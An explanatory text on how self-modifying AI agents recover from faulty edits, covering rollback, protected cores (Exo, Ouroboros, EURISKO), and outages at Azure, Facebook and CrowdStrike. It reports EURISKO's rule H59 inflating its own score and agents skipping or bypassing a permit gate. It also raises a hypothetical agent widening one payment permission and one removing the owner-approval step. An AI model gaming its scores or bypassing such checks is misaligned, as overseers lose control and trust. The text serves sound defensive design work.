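Most of these times come from InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), which drew on Microsoft's preliminary review. That review attributed the outage to a software defect that let the change bypass the safety checks. According to the December review, however, the checks ran and passed because the crash came later. The December review also explains how the snapshot went bad. A smaller outage on October 9 did involve a bypass. The protection system had blocked some faulty data, but engineers accidentally released it during a manual clean-up.

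The newest snapshot contained the fault, and Tiwari and colleagues do not specify which configuration the engineers deployed at 17:40. In a personal blog post, *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, mohitmishra786 reports that engineers removed the faulty entries from the snapshot by hand. However, the post dates the outage to the wrong year, and neither of Microsoft's reviews confirms the claim. Microsoft has since made it possible to return to any earlier snapshot with one click, so doing so was presumably harder in October.

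The service was also slow to return once it had a usable configuration. Servers must convert each customer's settings into a prepared file before using them, and they keep these files in a local cache. With the cache, a crashed server takes about an hour to recover. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Azure Front Door*, report that a defect in the recovery process discarded the cache. Servers had to convert hundreds of thousands of configurations again, which took about four and a half hours. An agent's host program could face a similar delay in running an old version if it stored the source code but not the libraries and built package that the code needs.

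Microsoft's main remedy was to make faults appear before the test ends. Servers now finish processing a configuration, including the risky parts, before they report success, and a fault should appear within 10 seconds. Each server also has a separate process, the "Food Taster", that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent out a deliberately faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about 5 seconds and customer traffic continued. The added precautions initially slowed worldwide changes to about 45 minutes, but Microsoft had cut that time to about 20 minutes by March.

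Saved copies worked much better in another Azure incident on September 30, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a wave of updates restarted many network gateways, which then could not fetch their configuration from an overloaded central service. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways applied the last-known-good copies on their own disks and restored their connections. The copies were sound because the fault was in the delivery of configurations, not in their contents.

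### How many old versions to keep

Keeping several older copies helps only if they go back far enough. Suppose a faulty version passes its test, the agent saves a new version every $g$ hours after that, and the fault shows itself after $D$ hours. If every later version inherits the fault, the number of bad copies is

$$1 + \lfloor D/g \rfloor.$$

The more often an agent modifies itself, the less time a fixed number of saved versions covers. If a fault takes 100 hours to appear, an agent that changes itself once a day has saved 5 bad versions by then, and the sixth most recent is good. An agent that changes itself every three hours has saved 34 bad versions, so a host program that keeps only the latest 30 has no good version left. Keeping one version a day for a month takes the same space and would preserve a good one.

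Finding the newest good version can also be slow. Searching 34 copies by testing the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, would take about five or six tests. If the only known test is to wait 100 hours, the search would take more than 20 days. It is usually better to restore a copy from before the whole doubtful period and reapply the wanted changes one at a time, as long as the old version can still read the database.

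### What spreads beyond the change

A faulty version may also have saved data that the agent will use later. MOSS, for example, leaves user data untouched when it restores an old image, so the restored version can still read memories that the rejected version saved.

Suppose the chat agent rewrites its calendar tool and the new tool shows every appointment an hour late. The owner complains, and the agent writes itself a skill that subtracts an hour. Two days later the host program detects the bad edit and restores the old tool.

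| What the faulty tool led to | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| A memory that the dentist's appointment is at four, when it is at three | Still wrong |
| A skill that subtracts an hour from calendar times | Makes correct times an hour early |
| A message telling the family to come at four | The family has read it |
| An entry that a relative copied into their own calendar | Outside the agent's reach |

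The skill was a sensible correction while the tool was faulty, and became a fault only when the tool was repaired. A health check just after the rollback could easily miss this fault, because the tool works and the agent uses the skill only when somebody asks about an appointment.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, organises the subject around this kind of spread. It uses "reusable influence" to mean a stored item's capacity to affect later decisions, and follows that influence as it changes form. A tool's output can become a summary, the summary can become a rule in a workflow, and the rule can become a document that other agents read. Blocking one bad action does not remove the stored item that caused it, or anything the agent derived from that item.

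Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attempt is enough to show that an attack works, but showing that a recovery worked requires considering every place where the influence might become active again. The survey found plenty of research on screening what enters an agent's memory and on blocking harmful actions, but little on repairing derived items or on testing an agent after it has resumed changing itself. So there is little evidence on how often a rollback leaves something harmful behind.

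The trouble can also begin without a faulty edit. Suppose the owner once tells the agent to pay a plumber without asking first. The agent saves this as a memory, and later turns several such memories into a skill for paying tradespeople. Each step is reasonable and no code is broken, but the agent now treats permission for one payment as permission for many. A host program searching for a bad version to undo would not find one, because no single version is faulty.

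To clean up after a bad change, the host program needs a record of what each stored item came from. Whenever the agent writes a memory or skill, the program could log which tools, files and earlier memories were in the model's context. It could then use these logs to trace everything the faulty calendar tool might have influenced, and set those items aside for review.

Deciding what counts as a link is difficult because a model's output can depend on anything in its context. If the log links each new memory to everything in the model's context, after a few weeks a single bad tool may be linked to most of the agent's memories, and setting them all aside would be little better than restoring an old backup. If the log links each memory only to the items the model lists as used, it will miss some real influences. For the chat agent, linking to the whole context is probably workable if the fault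 lasted two days, but not if it lasted six months.

The host program should also test the agent again after a period of normal work. It could ask about the dentist's appointment straight after the clean-up and again a week later. A wrong answer the second time would suggest that a surviving note had re-entered the agent's memory.

A rollback can't undo messages, payments or file deletions on other people's systems. Sah and colleagues note that irreversible effects require compensation, a new action that makes up for the earlier one as far as possible. The agent can tell the family the correct time, or ask the plumber to return a second payment. Compensation doesn't fully restore the original state. For example, a relative may already have missed the appointment. Sah and colleagues also describe GoEX, a system that runs language-model actions, undoes them where it can, and otherwise limits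 the possible damage in advance.

A host program can apply the same idea during a probation period by holding back irreversible actions. In a ten-minute trial of a new version, the chat agent could answer messages as usual while payments and deletions wait in a queue. If the trial fails, the host discards the queue along with the new version. Some replies sent during the trial may be wrong, but a family chat with a ten-minute delay after every change would be of little use.

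## The part the agent must not be able to change

A host program can time a trial, queue payments and restore an old version only while its code works. If the agent can edit the host program, one bad edit could disable both the agent and the host program. A second program could guard the host program, but it would need guarding too.

A chain of guards must either end at something the agent cannot change or close into a loop, as when the host program and the agent repair each other. A loop can handle any fault that damages only one of the two programs, which may be most faults. It fails when one edit breaks both, for example when the agent updates a library they share.

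Designers therefore usually end the chain at a protected core, the code and data that recovery depends on and that the agent must not be able to change. MOSS's host process is one example. A core is useful only if it is reliable enough to run unguarded, the agent really cannot change it, and it can complete a recovery without the agent's help.

### Why some of the program has to stay intact

Some systems can recover from almost any damage to their data without a guard. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilizing if it is certain to reach a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in. One example in the paper is a ring of $N+1$ simple machines. Each machine holds a number $S$ from 0 to $K-1$, where $K > N$, and can read the number $L$ that its left-hand neighbour holds. The machines follow two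 rules:

- Machine 0 may move if $L = S$. It then adds 1 to $S$, going back to 0 after $K-1$.
- Any other machine may move if $L \neq S$. It then copies $L$.

A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move. Once the ring reaches such a state, the permission to move passes around the ring, so the machines can take turns using a shared resource. The table shows four machines with $K = 4$ that start with arbitrary numbers.

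| Latest move | Numbers held by machines 0 to 3 | Machines that may move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Machine 2 copies machine 1 | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

If a fault deletes machine 2's rule instead of changing its number, machine 2 keeps that number forever, and machine 3 copies it. Machine 0 stops as soon as its number differs from machine 3's. Once machine 1 has copied machine 0, no machine can move, whatever numbers the ring started with.

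Later work states this condition explicitly. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) allows a fault to corrupt the state in any way, including the record of which instruction comes next, "as long as the program code stays intact". *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) similarly allows faults to corrupt working memory in any way, but not read-only memory. A self-modification changes the program, so an agent has no such guarantee for the code it edits.

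Dolev and Yagel (2008), in *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems*, propose reinstalling the whole operating system at regular intervals and restarting it. Another of their designs reinstalls only the executable code and checks that the stored variables still satisfy certain conditions. In *Stabilization enabling technology*, a simple reset circuit outside the processor triggers the reinstallation. The final safeguard is then hardware, as it is with a Linux watchdog timer under `nowayout`.

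Reinstalling the chat agent every night would also remove every useful change it had made. But the core can treat the agent's code as stored data that may be bad, and replace it from a saved copy. Only the core then has to stay intact. Reinstalling the core every night would do no harm, because it is not supposed to change between updates.

### EURISKO's damage to itself

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that could damage its own rules. EURISKO looked for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in areas such as chip design and a war game between spaceship fleets. Its rules could create, edit and delete other rules. Lenat also stored the main control loop in a form the rules could edit, but every edit to it caused bugs.

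One of EURISKO's subjects was Lisp, the language it was written in. It discovered atoms, Lisp's basic indivisible values, and overwrote part of their contents, which destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to prevent once EURISKO was able to do it.

One of EURISKO's new rules, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have changed any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

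A different rule called for deleting every rule EURISKO had made. The program happened to delete that rule among the first, which ended the deletions. In a random order, it would on average have deleted half of the others before reaching that one.

Protecting the scoring code would not have prevented this loss, because the rules were supposed to be editable. Only copies that the rules could not change could have restored them. During EURISKO's work on the war game, Lenat also reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time and removed bad rules. EURISKO's fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat attributed the win about 60% to human effort and 40% to the program. The win is therefore weak evidence that the program could have maintained its own rules without human help.

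### How Exo divides the agent

Exo, the agent runtime from Krentsel and colleagues, separates the editable program, called the executor, from protected code throughout. The division follows research on exokernels, operating systems whose core protects the machine's resources and leaves nearly all other decisions to ordinary programs.

| Protected core | Editable executor |
|---|---|
| The history of messages, tool calls and changes of executor | Prompts, and the choice of what the model sees |
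| Stored files and their earlier versions | Tools and skills |
| Credentials | Memory search and summaries |
| Access to the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works | Connections to outside services, and scheduling |
| The guardian, which controls whether a new executor may run | The agent's strategy for improving itself |

The executor's source code appears as files in the sandbox, so the agent can edit it with the tools it uses for other work. To run the edited version, the agent calls a tool that sends a request to the guardian. The guardian builds that version and activates it if it passes the check. The new executor then continues the same task with the same history, and the sandbox can stay as it was. The core records the request and its outcome.

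Krentsel and colleagues describe the runtime's state at step $t$, and the change to the next state, as

$$s_t = (d_t, e_t, \pi_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = K(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the stored data, $e_t$ is the contents of the sandbox, and $\pi_t$ is the active executor with its configuration. The executor chooses an operation $a_t$, and the protected mechanism $K$ carries it out.

The storage contract protects the history. If $H(d)$ is the history contained in $d$, then

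$$H(d_t) \preceq H(d_{t+1}),$$

where $\preceq$ means that the earlier history is an unchanged opening part of the later one. The agent can add to the record of a failed edit but cannot delete or reword it. Memories and task files may change, but the core keeps their earlier versions.

The replacement contract governs changes of executor. Let $\pi'$ be a candidate, and let the guardian $G$ return 1 to accept it and 0 to reject it. After a request for replacement,

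$$G(s_t, \pi') = 1 \implies \pi_{t+1} = \pi', \qquad G(s_t, \pi') = 0 \implies \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t.$$

The storage contract survives any finite series of edits, including edits that replace the executor, under three assumptions: the contract holds at the start, every operation on protected data goes through $K$, and every operation that $K$ permits preserves the contract. The proof is by induction. The contract holds at the start, and if it holds at step $t$, the next operation goes through $K$ and preserves it, so it also holds at step $t+1$.

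A similar argument applies to the executor. Suppose the guardian accepts only candidates with some property $C$, and the original executor has that property. At each step the core either keeps the current executor or installs one that the guardian has just accepted. Every executor therefore has $C$ when the core installs it.

The agent could still make useful changes with the core protected. In one run of a fighting task in an online game, it edited itself sixteen times and finished for \$3.71 in model costs. Codex and Pi, two coding agents that did not modify themselves, cost \$7.26 and \$7.95 on the same task. The experiments measured cost, speed and correctness, but Krentsel and colleagues did not break the executor deliberately to measure how often Exo recovers.

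### What Exo's contracts leave open

By default, the guardian checks only that the code builds, so the proof shows only that every installed executor built successfully. The chat agent's misplaced setting would pass this check because it does not stop the code from building. The new executor would start, read the setting and exit. The history and the old executor would be safe, but the agent would be down.

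The contracts prevent certain losses but don't guarantee that the agent will ever run again. Computer scientists call that kind of guarantee liveness. Krentsel and colleagues write that recovery from a hung executor needs an independent authority that can stop it and activate a fallback. In terms of the five recovery steps, Exo keeps the old versions and can restore and start one, but something else has to notice the failure, stop the executor and order the rollback. The watchdogs and timed trials described earlier could do this. A rollback also goes through the guardian, so the old version would have to build again, which could fail if a library it needs is no longer available.

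The proof's second assumption is easy to violate in practice. If someone can write to the storage directly, or has unrestricted rights to delete, some operations no longer go through $K$. Exo's development configuration leaves most files writable and does not enforce the restrictions. A developer could test an agent in that configuration for weeks without learning whether the protection works.

A restored sandbox can also be incomplete. With Docker, a common system for running containers, Exo's snapshots omit the memory of running processes and any source code that comes from the host machine.

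The boundary does more to protect recovery than to protect people from the agent. In Exo's README, the project's introductory page, Krentsel and colleagues list approvals among the executor's jobs. An agent could therefore remove the step that requires its owner's approval before it makes a payment, and both contracts would still hold.

Exo's core runtime is also large, with about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 in the starting policy that the agent can edit. If both had one serious bug per 1,000 lines, the core would contain twenty and the policy one. More people use and test the core than any one agent's edits, so its actual bug rate is probably lower. Recovery needs only part of the core, so a designer could put the saved versions and the code that restores them in a smaller program. A bug in credential storage, for example, could not then stop a rollback.

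### Ouroboros and its launcher

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that has been rewriting itself for months in regular use. A launcher outside the agent's repository starts the agent, supervises its processes and handles emergency stops. The repository holds nearly everything else, including the task loop, the tools, the prompts and the code that reviews the agent's changes.

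That last item would let the agent edit its own reviewer, which seems to defeat the purpose of review. Ouroboros restricts such edits with three modes, which the owner selects. In light mode, the agent cannot edit its repository. In advanced mode, it can make ordinary edits but not change the files that govern it. In pro mode, it can change those files too if the edit passes review, so the owner relies on the review code to block harmful edits to that same code.

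A change to the repository goes through these steps:

1. Fixed checks examine such things as version numbers and file sizes.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the exact change.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change. If too few of them respond, it cannot pass.
4. The system computes the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if anything has changed.

The second fingerprint prevents the agent from submitting one change for review and committing another. Another reviewer can check the change against the whole repository, but only in a setting that uses more context. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

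The emergency stop works without review. When an operator sends `/panic`, the supervisor reads the command before the agent can handle it and ends all the agent's processes. The agent's written constitution forbids it from delaying a stop, but the stop would work even if the model did not follow that rule. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it.

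Joi Lab's *Ouroboros* (README for version 5.3.0, April 2026) describes the desktop program in more detail. Fixed code prevents writes to critical files, and a language model also checks unfamiliar tools before they run. If no suitable model is available, the program shows a warning and lets the action go ahead, but critical files remain protected because blocking those writes doesn't require a model. The instructions for running Ouroboros from source start its server directly, apparently without the launcher. A developer who follows them may therefore lose some of the protection, as with Exo's development configuration.

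### What one long deployment can show

Hope, the longest-running Ouroboros agent its developers have publicly documented, operated for 161 days up to August 6, 2026. In that time it talked with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 commits to its own code. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which it resisted a shutdown.

In one incident, the agent's working copy of its code lost nearly all its files before they were committed. An existing rescue mechanism responded before an operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues class this mechanism as part of the agent, which may keep changing. Editable recovery code can clearly be useful, but here the operator's reset was still available if the rescue had failed.

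The deployment shows that an agent can change its core code about a thousand times over five months and still be running. It does not show how rare fatal changes are. Suppose, generously, that none of the 1,085 commits caused a permanent failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still give this result one time in twenty satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1085} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0028.$$

The data would therefore be compatible with as many as one permanent failure in every 360 commits, or almost three in every 1,000. The paper does not report how often the agent failed to start or how often people had to step in, so the real bound could be higher.

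Hope is also only one of the Ouroboros agents, and because it has run the longest, it is more likely than the others to have avoided a fatal change. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the launcher, the review, the model's skill or the operators' attention kept it running.

Hope made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the review recently blocked 63.5% of such attempts. If it had always blocked that share, about 556 would have passed over the whole period, barely half the number of commits. Either the review used to be more lenient, or many commits did not come from these attempts. The figures don't show which explanation is right, or how many of the blocked edits would have done harm.

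### A gate that the agents could edit

A check in the same repository as the code it governs is easy to weaken, even unintentionally. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes three weeks of building such a check for agents that worked on Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during concerts. Each change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that it passed its tests. Automated checks looked for the permit before anyone could merge the change.

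Agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times. Meiklejohn first made the written instructions firmer, but later agents ignored them. Meiklejohn then added a script to check each change before the agent uploaded it. The script ran only in copies of the repository where somebody had installed it, and an agent trying to finish its task had no reason to install it. It also checked the files in the working folder instead of the exact version the agent was uploading. Ouroboros uses its fingerprints to catch this kind of mismatch.

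The agents changed the gate because Meiklejohn had asked Claude to repair it, not because they were trying to escape control. Different sessions of the model wrote most of the fixes, which Meiklejohn then approved. One fix added a check that blocked any upload if a file had changed since the last commit. But the script produced a new evidence file before each upload, so the check blocked every upload, including one that carried a correction to the check.

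The worst failure came when the gate was working as intended. During a concert, a new animation blanked every page of the app. The change had a valid permit and passing tests, but the tests checked the page only while it was loading, and the page crashed when loading finished. Undoing the change normally would have meant passing the gate and all the automated tests. Without ten minutes to spare, Meiklejohn rolled back three releases directly through the app's hosting provider.

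That worked because the hosting company kept the old releases somewhere that neither the agents nor the gate controlled. A protected core should also have a way to restore an earlier version without the checks that new versions must pass. Ouroboros requires no new review for a return to an earlier reviewed version. This exemption needs limits because an agent could use it to undo a security fix. For the chat agent, the host program could allow an unreviewed rollback only when the owner asks for it or the current version has failed its health check.

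### Keeping the core out of reach

In OpenClaw's ordinary setup, the agent runs under its owner's account and may be able to edit any file the owner can, so moving the host program to another folder would not protect it. Even with separate accounts, the agent could affect the core indirectly.

| What the agent might do | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Edit the host program's files | A separate account that owns those files |
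| Use an administrator's password that it finds on disk | Keeping such passwords off the machine |
| Update a library that the host program uses | A private copy of the library for the host program |
| Fill the disk, so that the host program cannot save a version | Reserved disk space |
| Ask the owner to run a command that changes the core | An owner who finds out what the command does first |

The agent may do this while trying to fix something else, as with a watchdog's timeout. It might blame a slow restart on the host program and send its owner a command that shortens the trial to ten seconds, and a busy owner may well run the command.

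An append-only history makes the disk problem harder because nothing may delete old records, so an agent stuck in a loop can keep adding new ones until the disk is full. Limiting the agent's share of the disk protects the host program's space, but when the agent reaches the limit, the core has to refuse new records or stop the agent. Stopping the agent is safer for recovery, since the last records before a failure are often the most useful.

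The owner can test some of these protections before relying on them. A small script run under the agent's account could try to change the host program, delete a saved version and stop the timer, and the operating system should block each attempt. The script should run again after every system update, because an update can reset file permissions without any visible effect.

### When the fault is in the core

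Protecting the core from damage by the agent also prevents the agent from repairing it. Suppose the chat agent's host program tests each new version of OpenClaw with a status command, and a later release renames that command. The new release works, but the host program gets an error, treats the gateway as unhealthy and restores the old version. It does the same with every later release. The agent may understand the problem and still be unable to correct the command's name in the host program.

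This failure leaves the agent running, so the owner can fix it at leisure. A core can fail more seriously by acting on a healthy agent. If the host program also ran the renamed command every five minutes after the trial, it could repeatedly roll back a good version. The host program should therefore stop after two or three rollbacks in a row and leave one version running.

The size of the protected core is therefore a compromise, because enlarging it leaves fewer parts for the agent to break but more bugs that the agent cannot fix. A reasonable rule is to protect only the parts that recovery needs. The chat agent's calendar tool can stay outside the core, since the host program can restore an old version without it. The saved versions, the timer, the code that starts the gateway and the criteria for accepting a new version all belong in the core. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent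 could propose extra tests for the guardian as it discovers new ways to fail, while someone independent of the agent authorises any change to the criteria.

### Updating the core

Every core needs updates eventually, and a faulty update to the core can disable recovery just as a faulty self-modification can. The old core could supervise the trial of the new one, but it has to exit at some point. Whatever performs the switch is then the real core, and updating it carries the same risk.

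Updating the core less often still makes its failures much rarer. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 accepted changes led to two startup failures on average. If the agent makes that many changes in a year, the core can recover it from those failures. A core that changes four times a year, with the same 1 in 500 risk each time, fails on average once in 125 years. A small, unchanging switching program can supervise the core's updates and recover the core if one fails. But any bug in that program is permanent, so it should do very little. It might only start one of two stored copies of the core, and go back to the older copy if the newer one does not report within a set time.

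These numbers depend on the assumption that an update to the core is no riskier than a change to the agent. People may review a core update more carefully, but it can also break things that a change to the agent cannot. Each saved version of the agent depends on the core accepting certain requests. If the new core no longer accepts them, every saved version becomes unusable, though the current agent may keep working because someone updated it at the same time. The problem would not show until the next rollback. Before confirming a new core, the owner should use it to start the last-known-good agent as well as the current one.

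A new core also has to read the old history. It cannot convert the records in place without breaking Exo's storage contract, so it must either support every earlier format or write a converted copy beside the original. The copy takes more space, but if the update fails, the previous core can restart from the original records, which it can still read.

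## Repair by people and other agents when automatic recovery fails

When the fault is in the protected core, or the updater blocks a rollback, a person or another program has to repair the agent. Unlike a supervisor or a timed trial, they can diagnose a fault that nobody planned for. But the same fault may have removed something they need for the repair.

### The independence test

A repairer needs a way into the machine, credentials, working tools, knowledge of what changed and a safe version to install. The independence test is whether the fault that broke the agent could also have removed any of these. The table shows the test applied to the chat agent's travelling owner.

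| What the owner needs | What could provide it | How a fault could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | Remote login to the home computer | The agent has changed the firewall |
| Credentials | A login key on the owner's laptop | The agent has rewritten the list of accepted keys |
| Tools | The `openclaw doctor` command | The command is part of the package that the agent has just broken |
| Knowledge of what changed | The gateway's log | The log is on the computer that the owner cannot reach |
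| A safe version | The last-known-good configuration | A faulty version has overwritten it |

The misplaced setting would remove none of these. An owner who had set up remote login before the trip could run the `doctor` command from a hotel in a few minutes. A reboot might cause more trouble than the setting, because a computer with an encrypted disk may wait for someone to type the disk password before it starts anything, including remote login.

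A repair needs all five items at once, so small risks add up. If each item is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are available only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. A second, equally reliable source for each item raises this to $0.9975^5 \approx 99\%$ if the two sources fail independently. If both ways into the system use the same home internet connection, which is down 5% of the time, the figure falls to about 94%.

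### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over the company's own worldwide network, called the backbone. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, someone ran a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. According to Facebook (2021), the command instead took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus all went offline, for seven hours according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*.

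A health check then made the outage harder to repair. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that translate its domain names into IP addresses. If a site fails the check because it cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its DNS servers' addresses. This is useful when one site has a bad connection and the others can take over. With the backbone down, every site failed the check and withdrew its addresses, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

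The engineers who had to fix this could not access the data centres over the network. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main network fails, was also down. Facebook did not explain why in its report. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login.

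Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. That was slow because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they were on site. In October 2025, AWS's engineers could still reach the systems they had to repair, and they restored DynamoDB's DNS records in a little over two and a half hours. The faults were different, so the comparison is rough, but access seems to explain much of the gap in repair time.

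Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring all traffic at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm drills", in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The services came back without further widespread failures.

Facebook had never run a drill that simulated the loss of its whole backbone. Such a drill would probably have exposed the problem with the out-of-band network. Facebook said afterwards that it would look for ways to run one. It also promised stronger testing but kept its strict physical security, because it judged that better day-to-day protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It announced no change to the out-of-band network. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman had nothing to add to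 the published report.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

Facebook's engineers had to visit data centres, but many of CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their computers one at a time. Part of CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), that part loads early in startup so it can stop malware that launches before ordinary programs.

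CrowdStrike's Falcon software regularly downloads files of detection rules. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a kind of rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the last field. On July 19, a new rule required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's validation program was also written for 21 values, so it passed the rule. Falcon then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

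CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, by the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers recover, although the fault was not in its own software.

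A safe version was available from 05:27, but each time a crashed computer restarted, Falcon loaded the bad file from disk and could crash the machine again before it had downloaded the safe one. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart the computer, preferably with a network cable attached, because a wired connection comes up much faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, someone had to start it in safe mode or in the Windows recovery environment and delete the bad file by hand.

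Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, and a person repairing such a machine might need its recovery key. A repair image from CrowdStrike (2024) started the computer from separate media and deleted the faulty file almost automatically, but the person still had to enter the key first. If an organisation kept its keys on a Windows server, that server could have crashed too.

Virtual servers in the cloud were easier to repair. An administrator could detach the broken server's disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and put the disk back. The repair didn't require starting the broken system, so it avoided the race between the crash and the download.

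CrowdStrike also automated the repair through Falcon itself. When a computer contacted CrowdStrike's cloud, the cloud instructed Falcon to move the bad file into quarantine. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), from an organisation that supports American state and local governments, explains that this could take two or three restarts because Falcon might load the file before quarantining it. If each restart succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of recovering within $n$ restarts is

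$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each restart has an independent probability $p = 0.4$ of success, three restarts repair 78% of machines and ten repair over 99%. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a computer with slow Wi-Fi may crash before downloading the good file every time. CrowdStrike's *Dashboards to identify Windows hosts impacted by the content update defect* (2024) helped administrators find machines that might be stuck in a reboot loop and unable to contact the cloud.

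Administrators also had to check who was offering them help. CIS detected numerous phishing campaigns and fake websites aimed at organisations trying to recover. A person or AI agent rushing to make repairs could have followed an attacker's instructions.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by July 24, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was over 97% of what it had been the week before the update. By July 29 the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that had recovered. If half the installations had crashed, a 3% shortfall would mean that 6% of the crashed ones were still down after five days.

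The table applies the independence test to both incidents.

| What the repairer needs | Facebook, 2021 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | Lost, including the out-of-band network | Lost on machines that crashed before they could download the good file |
| Credentials | Partly lost, because the company's login was down | Available, unless a crashed server held the BitLocker keys |
| Tools | Many lost along with DNS | Safe mode and the recovery environment still worked |
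| Knowledge of what changed | Confirmed only on site | CrowdStrike had identified the bad file within 78 minutes |
| A safe version | Apparently intact | Intact on CrowdStrike's servers |

People had no quick way to reach the broken machines in either case. A safe version survived both times, so more backups would not have shortened either outage.

CrowdStrike's changes mostly make another bad file less likely and limit how many machines it would reach. Falcon now checks that a value exists before reading it, and CrowdStrike tests every field with a specific value. New rules go to a small group of machines before the rest. Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not of the rule files. They can now get rule files early, get them after the early group (the default), or pause them. None of these changes gives a computer that crashes early in startup a more reliable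 way to receive a repair.

### Repairing Windows computers that cannot start

The Windows recovery environment is a small separate system that starts when Windows repeatedly fails to boot. In 2024, a person usually had to be at the keyboard to use it. Microsoft has since added quick machine recovery, which lets the environment connect to the internet, look for a fix on Microsoft's servers, install it and restart the computer (Microsoft, *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*). If it finds no fix, the older recovery options remain. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that the feature would be on by default in the Home edition, while administrators would decide for Pro and Enterprise computers.

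Quick machine recovery depends on people at Microsoft understanding the fault. Ameser (2025), in *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows*, describes how Microsoft analyses crash data from many devices, then develops and tests a fix. Meanwhile the broken computer repeatedly checks for the fix, and Ameser recommends that it do so every 30 minutes for up to 72 hours. Administrators can save Wi-Fi credentials in advance so that the computer can connect without help. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that the feature does not roll computers back, so it cannot repair them until Microsoft publishes a fix.

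The Windows recovery environment can also break. Patch My PC's *Wouldn’t it be nice if we finally had real controls* describes an October update that left many devices stuck in the recovery environment without a working keyboard or mouse. The environment is on the same disk as Windows and receives its own updates, so it is only partly independent of the system it repairs.

Microsoft's point-in-time restore, released in June 2026, rolls a computer back to an earlier state. By default, it saves the whole system every 24 hours, including programs, settings and local files, and keeps each copy for 72 hours. According to *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available* (Vargas, 2026), someone at the machine has to start the restoration, and an encrypted machine needs its BitLocker key. The copies are stored on the same computer, so they are lost if its disk fails. If a fault takes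 more than 72 hours to appear, every remaining copy will contain it.

Cloud rebuild works without a healthy copy of Windows on the machine. It erases the system disk, then downloads Windows and the right drivers. Cybernews' *Microsoft is testing a new PC recovery option* reports that Microsoft is gradually releasing the feature to computers with the two latest versions of Windows 11. According to HotHardware's *New Windows 11 Cloud Recovery Restores PCs And Drivers*, the July 2026 preview worked only if the manufacturer had put a working network driver in the recovery environment. For the chat agent, a rebuild would remove almost any software fault, but it would also erase every memory and conversation that the owner had not backed up elsewhere.

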